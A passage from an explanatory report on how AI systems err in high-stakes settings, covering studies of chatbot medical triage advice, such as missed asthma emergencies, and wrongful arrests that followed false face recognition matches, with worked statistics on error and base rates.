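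Mirugwe (2026), in *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, credits much of the difference between TREWS and Epic's model to the nurses and intensive care doctors who helped design TREWS, but acknowledges that the two also differ in training data, definition of sepsis and the support hospitals gave them. Who receives the alert may also matter. RWJBarnabas Health, a hospital group in New Jersey, sent alerts from a different Epic score, which predicts general deterioration, straight to rapid response teams. Pennic (2026), in *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams*, reports that mortality fell by 18%.

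## Chatbots that advise how urgently to seek care

When someone at home asks a chatbot whether chest pain can wait until Monday, no clinician reads the answer before that person acts on it, whereas a sepsis alert goes to a nurse or doctor who can overrule it. Most health conversations with ChatGPT in the US take place outside clinic hours, according to OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026). OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that by July 2026 more than 300 million people a week were asking ChatGPT about health. The company says ChatGPT does not replace medical care, but people with symptoms still use it to decide whether to seek it.

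Clinicians call this decision triage. Under-triage, recommending less urgent care than the patient needs, can be fatal. Over-triage, recommending more urgent care than the patient needs, mostly wastes time and money, although enough of it can fill emergency departments with people who don't need to be there.

### A test of ChatGPT Health

On 7 January 2026 OpenAI opened ChatGPT Health, a separate space in ChatGPT for medical questions, to a small group of early users. Researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital group, tested it within days and reported the results in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026). They wrote two versions of each of 30 medical scenarios, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as laboratory results. They then made 16 variants of each of these 60 vignettes (short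 case descriptions) by changing the patient's race and sex, adding or omitting a remark from a friend or relative, and adding or omitting an obstacle to care, such as a lack of transport.

This produced 960 responses, each of which had to name one of four levels of urgency. Three physicians had set the correct level using clinical guidelines. For half of the vignettes, they accepted either of two neighbouring levels. The table covers only the other half, which had a single correct level.

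| Correct advice | Vignettes | Responses | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home (non-urgent) | 8 | 128 | 35% |
| See a doctor within weeks (semi-urgent) | 8 | 128 | 93% |
| See a doctor within 24 to 48 hours (urgent) | 10 | 160 | 77% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 4 | 64 | 48% |

Overall accuracy on these cases was 66%, but that figure doesn't show where the errors were. ChatGPT Health did well on cases of medium urgency and badly on the least and most urgent ones. Its errors on non-urgent cases were fairly harmless, since most overstated the urgency by one level and none sent a patient to an emergency department. In 52% of its responses to emergencies, however, it advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

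Adding test results raised accuracy from 55% to 78%, mostly by reducing over-triage of non-urgent cases. It did not help with emergencies, where under-triage rose from 47% to 56%, a difference that could be due to chance. In any case, few people at home have laboratory results to type in.

### Two conditions behind the emergency figure

The 52% comes from 33 misses in 64 responses to only four vignettes. The vignettes described two conditions, a severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood dangerously acidic. Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested four textbook emergencies in a separate analysis.

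| Emergency | Responses | Under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack, symptoms only | 16 | 15 |
| Asthma attack, with test results | 16 | 13 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 16 | 0 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis, with test results | 16 | 5 |
| Stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection | 128 | 0 |

Asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 misses. The headline figure is the average of an 88% miss rate for asthma and a 16% miss rate for ketoacidosis, so it depends heavily on the choice of conditions. Pooling all six conditions gives 33 misses in 192 responses, or 17%. The 16 variants of each vignette are also nearly the same case, so the 64 responses are much weaker evidence about emergencies in general than responses to 64 different emergencies would be.

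The result is still worrying for people with asthma. The responses often mentioned the warning sign and then discounted it. One noted that carbon dioxide was building up in the patient's blood, which suggests that breathing is failing, but cited the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring. Girish Nadkarni, one of the researchers, said in OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026) that the problems arose in cases with an "element of time". A stroke is an emergency as soon as symptoms appear, whereas an asthma attack may become one over the next few hours.

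Remarks by friends and relatives, such as "it's nothing serious", also affected the advice. In vignettes with two acceptable levels of urgency, the remarks raised the share of responses that changed level from 3% to 13%. Some remarks were false alarms, and only 21 of the 40 changes were towards less urgent care. Nearly all the changed advice stayed within the range the physicians accepted. The remarks had no significant effect in cases with one right answer, so this is a weaker finding than the missed asthma attacks.

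ChatGPT Health handled suicidal thoughts more erratically. It can show a banner that links to a crisis line. For a 27-year-old who had thought about an overdose, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message described only symptoms, but in none of the 16 when it also included normal blood test results. Ramaswamy and colleagues then tested 14 vignettes about suicidal thoughts, and ten never triggered the banner in 160 responses. The banner appeared more reliably for a patient who had not considered a method than for patients who had, although having a method in mind usually signals greater danger. Medical Economics notes that, by OpenAI's count, more than a million ChatGPT users a week send messages with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

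### The same cases in four formats

The test resembled an exam, with a prompt that told ChatGPT Health to pick one of four letters, use only the information in the message and ask no questions. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) investigated how much of the result was due to this format.

They first gave their own asthma case to five models, asking each 25 times to choose a lettered option and 25 times to answer in free text. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of its 25 lettered answers and in all 25 of its free-text answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended it in none of its lettered answers and in all 25 of its free-text answers. Two Claude models recommended it every time in both formats.

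Fraile Navarro and colleagues then ran the 60 original vignettes through six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They used only the basic variant of each vignette, without remarks from relatives or obstacles to care. Half of the formats kept the original wording, and the other half used a physician-checked rewrite that gave the same facts in a patient's voice. Two of the models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, also scored the free-text answers by assigning each to one of the four levels.

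| Wording | Form of answer | Accuracy, all 60 vignettes | Under-triage, four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter | 82% | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 81% | 35% |
| Patient's voice | Free text | 79% | 50% |
| Patient's voice | Letter | 84% | 21% |

Overall accuracy varied by less than six percentage points across formats, but emergency under-triage was three times as high in the worst format as in the best. Free text also made the emergency results worse here, whereas it improved results in the first asthma experiment. It would therefore be wrong to adjust the original 52% downward on the assumption that an exam format always exaggerates failures.

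Much of the increase seems to come from how the scoring treated conditional advice. The scoring models assigned the level "within 24 to 48 hours" to every free-text answer that counted as a miss, but these answers usually urged the patient to be seen the same day. For ketoacidosis without test results, a typical answer told the patient to check their blood sugar and ketones immediately, see someone that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient could not take them. The scoring models had instructions to judge the main recommendation and disregard such conditions. By a rough keyword count, 60% of all free-text answers made more urgent care depend on something the patient had to check or report.

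Whether an answer like that is a dangerous error depends on what the patient does next. A patient who has a meter and uses it may be on the way to hospital within minutes, while one who takes in only "be seen today" may wait until the evening. A single letter doesn't record this difference, and a test that ends after one message can't measure it.

*Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage* (Harada, 2026), a small Japanese study, illustrates the same scoring problem. Harada had an older, cheaper model fill in separate fields for what to do, when to do it and what to do if things got worse. In urgent cases the action was almost always too mild, often self-care, even when the timing field called for immediate action. Scoring only the timing field would have given a much more favourable result. However, the prompts told the model to answer as a layperson, so its miss rate is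 weak evidence about a chatbot that gives advice.

The replication does not refute several of the original findings. Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health, which was unavailable in their region, so their 17% cannot replace the 52% found for that product. The fairest comparison is with ChatGPT Health's answers to the basic variants of the four emergency vignettes, one of which it under-triaged. They also did not test the crisis banner, which is part of the product and not the underlying model. They acknowledge that because each format produced new answers, comparing formats cannot fully separate changes in the advice from changes in how it was scored.

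The asthma case without test results remained a problem in every format. At best, the six models recommended emergency care in 4 of 12 responses, and ChatGPT Health did so in 1 of 16. Either all of these models share a weakness or the official answer is too strict. Ramaswamy and colleagues write that no experienced clinician would delay treatment in the cases ChatGPT Health missed. The physician who reviewed the answers for Fraile Navarro and colleagues disagreed about the asthma patient, who could still speak in full sentences. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 misses, so if the reviewer is right, most of the misses behind the headline figure may not be errors.

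### OpenAI's reply and tests of newer models

According to Medical Economics, OpenAI objected that it built ChatGPT Health for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, not for recommendations based on a single prompt. Karan Singhal, who leads the company's health AI team, told Axios' *Future of Health Care* that OpenAI's latest GPT-5 models correctly refer nearly 99% of emergencies. In July, Ashley Alexander, a vice president, put the figure above 99% and said the models also avoid unnecessary referrals to emergency care 99% of the time, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*.

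Both figures come from the company's own evaluations. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that physicians write the scoring criteria, and reports that a panel of physicians found fewer missed warning signs in answers from one new model, GPT-5.5 Instant, than in answers written by other physicians. That is encouraging, but the meaning of a 99% success rate, like that of a 52% failure rate, depends on which emergencies the test included, how many there were and who decided the right answers. By the earlier calculation, a test needs about 299 emergencies with no misses to support a miss rate below 1%.

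Even if both figures hold in ordinary use, the number of errors could be large. Suppose one in 1,000 of the 300 million weekly users has an emergency. Each week, ChatGPT would then send 297,000 of these 300,000 people to emergency care and fail to send 3,000. It would also send about three million people who did not need to go. Only 9% of its emergency referrals would be right because, as in the screening example, the base rate is low. The assumed share of emergencies is a guess, but it would have to be about ten times higher before even half of the referrals were right.

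The January test used a version of GPT-5-mini, but by July the product ran on GPT-5.5 Instant for free users and GPT-5.6 Sol for paying users. Two studies have tested recent ChatGPT models through the public website, but neither reused the January vignettes or tested the Health feature.

In July 2026, Xiao, Liao and colleagues asked three models 150 questions about breathing and lung problems, 50 of which described emergencies (*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, 2026). ChatGPT-5.5 advised less urgent care than was needed in 8% of the emergencies, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 16% and Grok 4.1 in 22%. If ChatGPT-5.5 missed only 1% of emergencies, it would miss four or more out of 50, as it did here, in only about one such test in 600. Either OpenAI's evaluations contain easier emergencies, or its graders apply different standards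 from the respiratory physicians in this study. Either explanation is a reason not to assume that the 99% from OpenAI's evaluations applies to patients who are struggling to breathe.

Results in urology were better. For *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, Cai, Bi and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 vignettes in Chinese. Half described emergencies, and some included misleading cues, such as a patient playing down the symptoms. The researchers submitted each vignette three times to six chatbots, including GPT-5.6 Sol, without prescribing an answer format. Two urologists then sorted the 900 responses by whether they advised emergency care, a routine appointment or observation at home.

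Overall accuracy was 89%. The six models each identified between 93% and 100% of emergencies, and four of them, including GPT-5.6 Sol, missed none. They also rarely sent anyone to the emergency department needlessly, which matters because, as Cai and colleagues point out, a system that always recommends emergency care would miss no emergencies either. Most of the models' mistakes were in choosing between a routine appointment and staying at home.

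The researchers also counted, for each model, how many of the 25 emergency vignettes led to the wrong advice in at least one of the three runs. Chatbots can answer the same question differently each time, and a user normally sees only one answer. Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong advice in 5 of its 75 emergency responses (7%), and those five came from three of the 25 vignettes (12%). The 7% estimates how often a user with one of these emergencies would receive the wrong advice. The 12% is more useful for finding weaknesses to fix, because it counts every emergency in which the model gave the wrong advice at least once. Three runs will still miss many rare failures. If a model gives the wrong advice one time in ten, there is a 73% chance that all three runs will be right.

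The evidence for the models with no misses is also limited. It covers only 25 cases, because three runs of one vignette test the same emergency. If these were a random sample of urological emergencies, a model that passed all of them could still fail on up to 11% of such cases, at 95% confidence.

Cai and colleagues rated 3.1% of responses as dangerous, meaning they could cause delay, harm or unsafe self-treatment. Some of these responses gave the correct level of urgency. Two models told a man with a trapped foreskin and signs of poor blood flow to go to the emergency department, but also explained in detail how to try to fix it himself first. One of them, DeepSeek V4, identified every emergency but had the highest rate of dangerous errors, at 5.3%. A safety test that records only the level of urgency would have missed the dangerous self-treatment advice.

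In another case, a 58-year-old man with diabetes had a slight fever, and numbness and swelling between the genitals and the anus. These are possible signs of Fournier gangrene, a fast-spreading infection that kills tissue. Claude attributed the numbness partly to his diabetes. It recommended a routine appointment "today or tomorrow", and emergency care only if his temperature passed 38.5 °C, the swelling spread or he developed substantial pain. Both urologists judged that this advice relied too heavily on pain and a fever threshold, and could falsely reassure him.

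### When people use the advice

In all of these tests, researchers sent the chatbots messages prepared in advance. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, examined what happens when ordinary people write the messages themselves. They randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the UK to use either one of three chatbots or any other source they would normally use at home, usually a search engine or the National Health Service website. Each participant read up to two of ten medical scenarios, chose one of five levels of care, from self-care to an ambulance, and named the conditions they thought relevant.

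| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the full scenario | 95% | 56% |
| People using the same models | Less than 34.5% | Less than 44.2% |

People with a chatbot were no better at choosing the level of care than people without one, and worse at naming a relevant condition. Participants in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was.

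The transcripts show that users left out important details and then failed to pick out the right suggestion. Given the full scenario, the models named a relevant condition at least 91% of the time, but in conversation they did so only 66% to 73% of the time, largely because of the missing details. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message was incomplete. The chatbots mentioned about two possible conditions per conversation, only a third of which were correct, and users were hardly better than chance at identifying the correct ones.

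The chatbots were also inconsistent. Two participants sent nearly identical descriptions of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain. The chatbots advised one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Tests without real users did not predict these failures. The models sometimes scored above 80% on medical exam questions about a condition that fewer than 20% of their users handled correctly. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with an AI model playing the patient, the simulated patients chose the right level of care 57% of the time and varied much less than real people. A developer who relied on either test would have overestimated how well the chatbot helps its users.

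The participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ in autumn 2024, and OpenAI told OPB that it has since corrected some of the problems. Newer models may ask better questions, which would recover some of the missing details. The participants were also paid a small amount to imagine their symptoms. Real patients know more about how they feel, but they may be frightened or in pain. The size of the gap in 2026 is uncertain, and better scores when models are tested without users do not show that it has closed.

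### The error rate a safety claim needs

A claim that a triage chatbot is safe should rest on the share of people with a real emergency who choose less urgent care than they need after using it. Overall accuracy is not enough because it treats too much urgency and too little as equal errors. How often the model itself recommends too little urgency is not enough either, because patients leave out symptoms and misread advice. None of these studies measured the share of users who made this error with a current model. Bean and colleagues came closest, but they used older models and hypothetical illnesses.

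Developers should report that rate separately for each kind of emergency, because the results for asthma and stroke differed so much in the January test. Testing the model alone is still useful as a first check, because a chatbot that misses an emergency when it has all the facts will probably not do better with only some of them, unless it asks for the rest.

The rate should also be compared with what people would have done without the chatbot. Bob Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, argued in Axios that the status quo is dangerous too. Someone who can't reach a doctor may wait, and a chatbot that sends nine in ten such people to hospital could save lives despite its misses. In July 2026 a Florida man sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT's advice delayed his treatment for a blood clot in the lung (CBS News, *ChatGPT's medical advice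 nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*; Fierce Healthcare). Here too, even if the advice was as bad as he alleges, the harm it did depends on how soon he would have sought care without it.

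## Face recognition and wrongful arrests

Police who use face recognition normally have time to check its results. The software compares a photograph of an unknown person, often a frame from a security camera, with photographs of known people and lists those who look most similar. A detective then decides whether to investigate anyone on the list. In one Florida case, the police arrested the wrong man even though about eight months had passed since the search.

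### Searching a gallery of faces

Face recognition has two uses. One-to-one comparison checks whether two photographs show the same person, as when a phone unlocks for its owner. One-to-many search compares one photograph (the probe image) with every face in a gallery, which may contain millions of mugshots and driving licence photographs.

For both jobs, the software finds the face in the image and converts it into a template, a set of numbers that describes its features. It then compares two templates and calculates a similarity score. A phone unlocks if the score is above a fixed threshold. A search calculates a score for every face in the gallery and lists the highest-scoring people in order.

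The score measures how close two templates are, so a "93% match" does not mean a 93% chance that the two photographs show the same person. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights group, explains this in its *First Amended Complaint* (2026), filed on behalf of the man in the Florida case. The chance that the photographs show the same person also depends on how many other people in the gallery look similar, and on whether the offender is in the gallery at all.

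If the offender's photo is not in the database, a face recognition search still returns a ranked list of the closest matches, and every name on it is wrong. A larger database is more likely to include the offender, but it also makes a wrong match more convincing. The closest of 1,000 strangers may look only vaguely like the offender, while the closest of 30 million may look almost identical.

The expected number of false matches grows in proportion to the size of the gallery. Let f be the false match rate, the chance that the faces of two different people score above the threshold. A search of N faces makes N comparisons, so the expected number of false matches is N × f. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − f)^N. The table shows both values for a false match rate of one in a million.

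| Faces in the gallery | Expected false matches | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (unlocking a phone) | 0.000001 | 0.0001% |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 10,000,000 | 10 | 99.995% |

Software that falsely matches one face in a million would be excellent for unlocking a phone, but it produces about ten false matches when police search ten million faces. Even if the offender is among those faces and the software finds him, only one of the about 11 people it flags is the right one. Police databases can be larger. FACES, a system that the sheriff's office in Pinellas County runs for police across Florida, held more than 38.5 million images in 2022, according to the ACLU, and at least 196 agencies could search it.

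### Where to set the threshold

As with sepsis alerts, raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases misses. Suppose police run 1,000 searches of a gallery of ten million, and the gallery contains the offender in half of them. The figures in this table are invented, but the pattern is typical.

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| False match rate | 1 in a million | 1 in a billion |
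| Offenders found, out of 500 | 475 | 350 |
| False matches | 10,000 | 10 |
| Share of matches that are right | 5% | 97% |

The high threshold makes a match far more trustworthy, but the police lose 125 correct leads. A detective with an unsolved case may well prefer the low threshold, because it returns more of the correct leads and investigators can rule out false matches later. For the same reason, investigators often search with no threshold and ask for the 20 or 50 closest faces. A poor probe image can give the true offender a low score, and a strict threshold would then remove him from the list.

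Without a threshold, the software no longer limits false matches. At least 19 people on a list of 20 are not the offender. If the offender is in the gallery in half of searches and ranks first in 90% of those, the top candidate is the offender in 45% of searches. The person reviewing the list has to catch the errors, which is hard because the software picks people who look like the offender. The ACLU cites an average error rate of about 30% for professional face examiners on simulated searches.

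### Good photographs, poor photographs and unequal errors

NIST, the US standards agency, runs the best-known tests of face recognition. In its 2018 test of one-to-many search, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka found that the best algorithms failed to find the right person in about 0.2% of searches when the photographs were good portraits and the gallery held 12 million people. The best algorithms have improved since. But the 0.2% figure covers only searches for people who were in the gallery, so it doesn't measure how often the software flags an innocent person when the offender isn't in the gallery.

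The results were worse for poor photographs. For at least 10% of the images, which were of low quality or taken many years apart, the software often still found the right person but scored the match no higher than false matches, so no threshold could separate true matches from false ones. William Crumpler of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, reported in 2020 that one leading algorithm had an error rate of 0.1% on mugshots and 9.3% on pictures taken in uncontrolled conditions. Better software can narrow that gap but probably not close it, because a blurred or shadowed picture of a face contains less information.

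Error rates also differ between demographic groups. When the same NIST researchers tested 189 algorithms in 2019, they found the largest differences in false positives. In one-to-one comparison, many algorithms wrongly matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white faces. False positives were also more common for women than for men, and for children and elderly people than for middle-aged adults. In one-to-many search, African American women had the highest false positive rates, but some algorithms showed little difference between groups. A police force can therefore partly avoid the problem by choosing one of those algorithms.

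In a December 2025 report, the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's measurement institute, tested the software that British police use to search the photographs in their national database and found large differences in its accuracy. The table shows the false positive identification rate at a low threshold setting. This rate is the share of searches for people who are not in the gallery that return at least one false match.

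| Person in the probe image | False positive identification rate |
|---|---|
| White | 0.04% |
| Asian | 4.0% |
| Black | 5.5% |
| Black man | 0.4% |
| Black woman | 9.9% |

At that setting, a search for a Black woman who was not in the database would wrongly match her to someone else about one time in ten, compared with about once in 2,500 searches for a white person. The rate for Black women was about 25 times the rate for Black men, so the combined figure for Black people understates the risk to women.

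The Guardian reported in December 2025 that police chiefs had already raised the threshold after an earlier review found similar bias, but reversed the decision a month later when forces complained of too few leads. According to police documents, the higher threshold greatly reduced the differences between groups, but it also cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%. Many of the lost matches were presumably false, but these percentages are not enough to tell how many.

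### Robert Dillon and the Jacksonville arrests

Wrongful arrests can also happen without unequal error rates. In November 2023 a white man in a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, repeatedly asked a girl under 12 to leave with him. Police later arrested Robert Dillon, a 52-year-old crab fisherman who lives more than 300 miles away in Fort Myers. The following account comes mainly from the ACLU's complaint, whose allegations no court has yet tested.

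An officer used his phone to photograph a computer screen showing the restaurant's security footage. In the pictures, the suspect's face was turned to one side and partly in shadow. The lead investigator, Scott O'Connell, sent pictures of the suspect to other police agencies. A sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran them through face recognition and, according to O'Connell's notes, reported "a 93% match on facial features" to Dillon. The ACLU says the sergeant did not disclose how many other candidates the search returned or how they scored, and did not warn about the image quality.

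O'Connell called Dillon the same day. Dillon said he had never been to Jacksonville Beach and had a scar from his hairline to his nose. In January 2024 an officer showed six photographs to the restaurant's manager, who picked Dillon's and wrote that she was "100%" sure. O'Connell also requested licence plate camera records, which showed neither of Dillon's vehicles in the county around the date of the incident. The case was then inactive for six months before O'Connell applied for a warrant.

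| What the police had, according to the complaint | Did the judge receive it? |
|---|---|
| A "93% match" | Yes |
| The manager's choice of Dillon's photograph | Yes |
| The manager's description of the suspect as a regular customer | No |
| Dillon's home being over 300 miles away | No |
| Dillon's denial and his description of his scar | No |
| No sightings of his vehicles in the county | No |
| The poor quality of the probe image | No |

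The simplest check was to ask how Dillon could be a regular customer when he lived over 300 miles away. Distance is useful evidence after any search of a large gallery, because the look-alikes it finds may live anywhere in the state, while a regular customer probably lives nearby. Investigators could also have compared Dillon's scar with the footage. The licence plate records suggested he was not the man in the footage too, but they were weaker evidence because he could have travelled in someone else's car.

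A better investigation might have found the real offender. He collected food without ordering at the counter, so he had probably ordered online, and the ACLU argues that the restaurant's records could have led to a name, phone number or payment card. It alleges that the police never asked for them. A false match can harm people other than the wrongly accused, because detectives stop looking for the real offender once they think they have found him.

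Dillon spent a night in jail and pledged the title to his truck to pay for his release. Prosecutors dropped the case within weeks, but he needed nearly a year to clear the arrest from his record, according to ABC News' *Man sues law enforcement alleging AI facial recognition technology* (2026). The Jacksonville Beach police and the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office declined to comment to ABC News. The Pinellas sheriff's office, a defendant at the time but not in the amended complaint, replied that face recognition results are "never 'matches'" and that any officer who treated one as grounds for arrest was to blame.

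The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office has had similar cases. According to the ACLU, its officers accused Jalil Richardson of Charlotte, North Carolina, of car theft after a false match and a photo array (a set of photographs shown to a witness). He spent nearly three months in jail before prosecutors dropped all charges in May 2026. *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026) describes another innocent man, whom Payne calls Nick. He lost $45,000, and a court separated him from his daughter for a time.

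### Angela Lipps and Alain Vizcay Osorio

Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother in Tennessee, spent much longer in jail after being accused of bank fraud in Fargo, North Dakota, a state she says she had never visited. She is suing the city and a detective, Lucas Heck, for $10 million, and ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026) sets out her allegations. A woman had used a fake identity card at several banks. An investigator in neighbouring West Fargo ran the card's photograph through facial recognition software, which returned a photograph of Lipps from social media. Heck, who is not accused of using the software himself, then asked for a warrant.

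Police arrested Lipps in July 2025 while she was looking after a neighbour's children, and she left jail on 24 December, slightly less than the six months that news reports usually give. The Fargo case was only part of the reason she was held so long. She spent several months in a Tennessee jail while the authorities there dealt with alleged probation violations from an unrelated matter. After her transfer to North Dakota, she could not pay the $100,000 bond. By the time she got out, she had lost her home and her car.

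Even perfect software could not have settled the case, because the search compared Lipps with the photograph on a fake card, which may show someone other than the person using it. The security footage showed the woman who was in the banks. According to the lawsuit, she differed from Lipps in build, facial features and tattoos, so a careful comparison should have caught the error. Bank records later showed that Lipps had been in Tennessee at the time. Investigators could have sought those records before the arrest, instead of leaving her to obtain them from jail.

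Fargo's police at first denied any wrongdoing. In March 2026 Dave Zibolski, then the police chief, admitted that his department had made errors and apologised to the community, but not to Lipps (Ratanpal, 2026, *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest*). The city declined to comment on the lawsuit.

The third case has produced an important ruling. Ryan Kilmer, a detective in Florence, Kentucky, identified Alain Vizcay Osorio as the man who had tried to cash a fraudulent cheque. Osorio alleges that Kilmer relied only on face recognition. Osorio went to jail, and prosecutors dropped the charges in 2025 after he showed that he had not been at the bank when someone presented the cheque. Checking his whereabouts was an obvious step to take before an arrest. Kilmer denies wrongdoing.

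On 6 November 2026 a federal judge, S. Chad Meredith, refused to dismiss Osorio's lawsuit. He wrote that the US Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). At this stage, Meredith also denied Kilmer qualified immunity, which protects officials from lawsuits unless they broke clearly established law. He saw "good reason" to think that no judge would have issued the warrant if Kilmer had fully explained how he identified Osorio. A judge deciding whether to dismiss a lawsuit assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so Osorio still has to prove them.

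### Why a witness may only repeat the error

The ruling concerns an unsupported match, but police often have other evidence too. According to the ACLU, 15 publicly known wrongful arrests in the US had followed false matches by July 2026, and in more than half of them a witness had picked the innocent person from a photo array. The manager who identified Dillon was one such witness.

A photo array usually contains one suspect and several "fillers", people known to be innocent who resemble the suspect. It is a reasonable test if the police found the suspect through evidence unrelated to his appearance, such as a fingerprint. An innocent suspect found that way has no particular reason to look like the offender, so the witness is unlikely to pick him. Face recognition removes this protection because it selects people who look like the offender. The fillers are chosen to resemble the suspect,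 so they usually look less like the offender than he does. A good memory of the offender may therefore lead a witness to pick an innocent suspect.

Suppose, for illustration, that a suspect has a 50% chance of being guilty before the witness sees any photographs, and that witnesses pick a guilty suspect 70% of the time. If they pick an ordinary innocent suspect 10% of the time, an identification raises the chance of guilt to 0.70 / (0.70 + 0.10), or 88%. If an innocent suspect would be a look-alike, whom they pick 60% of the time, an identification raises it only to 0.70 / (0.70 + 0.60), or 54%. The witness may be equally confident in both cases.

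Such a positive identification adds very little to the match. It fails the test for an independent check because the software selected the face the witness saw, even though she never saw the software's output. The ACLU argues that the identification "merely repeats" the match, which is slightly too strong. A witness might notice something the software missed, and one who rejects every photograph gives the police a good reason to doubt the match.

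An officer who compares the two photographs also sees the likeness that produced the score, and a high score may persuade him before he looks. Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for this tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgement. According to the ACLU, police relied on an officer's confirmation of the match, rather than a photo array, in the arrests of Nijeer Parks in New Jersey and Alonzo Sawyer in Maryland.

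### The rule that a match is only a lead

Police departments usually respond that a match is only a lead and that officers must confirm it by other means. The rule is sound, but it did not prevent these arrests. Jacksonville Beach's written policy described results as "strictly investigative leads" more than a year before the incident at the McDonald's. Osorio alleges that Florence had a similar policy. In Reno, Nevada, an officer testified that an arrest based on face recognition needed corroboration and that he had none when he arrested a man named Killinger, according to the complaint quoted in Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*.

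Rules that require police to corroborate a face recognition match rarely define corroboration. The ACLU alleges that the Jacksonville Beach policy did not cover how to judge the quality of a probe image, what other evidence an officer needed, how to build a photo array after a match, or what to disclose to a judge. An officer could show a witness a photo of the look-alike the system had returned, get an identification, and sincerely believe he had followed the policy. Detroit and Indiana have closed this gap by prohibiting arrests based only on a match followed by a photo lineup.

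Courts alone may not close this gap. Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff for carjacking in February 2023, when she was eight months pregnant, after a false face recognition match and a photo array. She spent ten hours in jail. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that a federal judge, Judith Levy, called the arrest "troubling for many reasons" but dismissed Woodruff's lawsuit against the officer who prepared the warrant. Osorio's claim has survived so far because it alleges that the detective had no corroboration at all. A department that responds to that ruling only by obtaining a witness identification first could go on making the same mistake.

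A useful rule would require evidence that does not depend on the suspect's face, such as phone location, payment records, fingerprints or a verified link to the place. It would also require officers to look for evidence that could rule the suspect out, and to give the judge everything they find. In Dillon's case, O'Connell requested the licence plate records, but according to the ACLU he left the result out of his application, so the check had no effect.

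Judges and defendants also need to know when police have used the software. In a murder case in Cleveland, Ohio, police sent an image from a shop's camera to a state intelligence group, which searched for the face using Clearview AI's software. The ACLU of Ohio argues that police improperly hid the face search when they applied for a search warrant. Prosecutors reply that the match was only one part of a larger investigation, according to Biometric Update's *Ohio case could redefine legal standards for police use of facial recognition*. A judge can assess that claim only if the warrant application describes the face search.

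Such secrecy is one reason to treat the count of 15 wrongful arrests as a minimum. The ACLU's list does not include Osorio or Killinger, and some people never learn how the police found them. Some cases on the list became known only years later. In 2021, Maryland police arrested Kimberlee Williams, an Oklahoma grandmother who had never been to Maryland, but her case did not become public until April 2026. Yu and Wessler, in *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance*, count her as the fourteenth. Nobody can calculate an error rate from these cases, because there is no public total of searches or of the arrests that followed them.

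### The case for using it

That missing total also makes it hard to weigh the harm against the benefits, which police and vendors consider large. Security cameras often record crimes that have no other leads, and a face recognition search takes minutes, while detectives might spend weeks on mugshots and public appeals. Britain's policing minister, Sarah Jones, called face recognition the biggest breakthrough since DNA matching. Under a model policy from the Kentucky League of Cities (2025), departments should balance people's privacy against the technology's "public safety benefits". Vendors such as Clearview AI also cite high scores in NIST's tests, though the best scores come from good photographs.

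Supporters of face recognition can fairly point out that police also arrest innocent people without it. Witnesses picked the wrong person from photo arrays long before police had this software, and a detective may rely on rumour or a vague description. A ban would prevent arrests like Dillon's, but it would also leave free some offenders whom a search would have found. At least 20 US jurisdictions, including San Francisco and Boston, have banned police use, according to the ACLU. Others allow it with restrictions, which makes sense if officers can reliably rule out false matches before anyone goes to jail.

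The software can also help an innocent person. In 2022 the New York Times reported that Florida prosecutors had charged a man named Andrew Conlyn over a fatal car crash. Conlyn insisted he had been the passenger and a stranger had pulled him from the wreck. His lawyer used Clearview AI to search for the stranger's face, taken from police body camera footage, and found a name. The man confirmed that he had pulled Conlyn from the passenger seat, and prosecutors dropped the charges. Here too the match was only a lead, but the lawyer could test it by asking the man what he had seen, which did not depend on his appearance.

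## Tesla's driving software in glare, fog and dust

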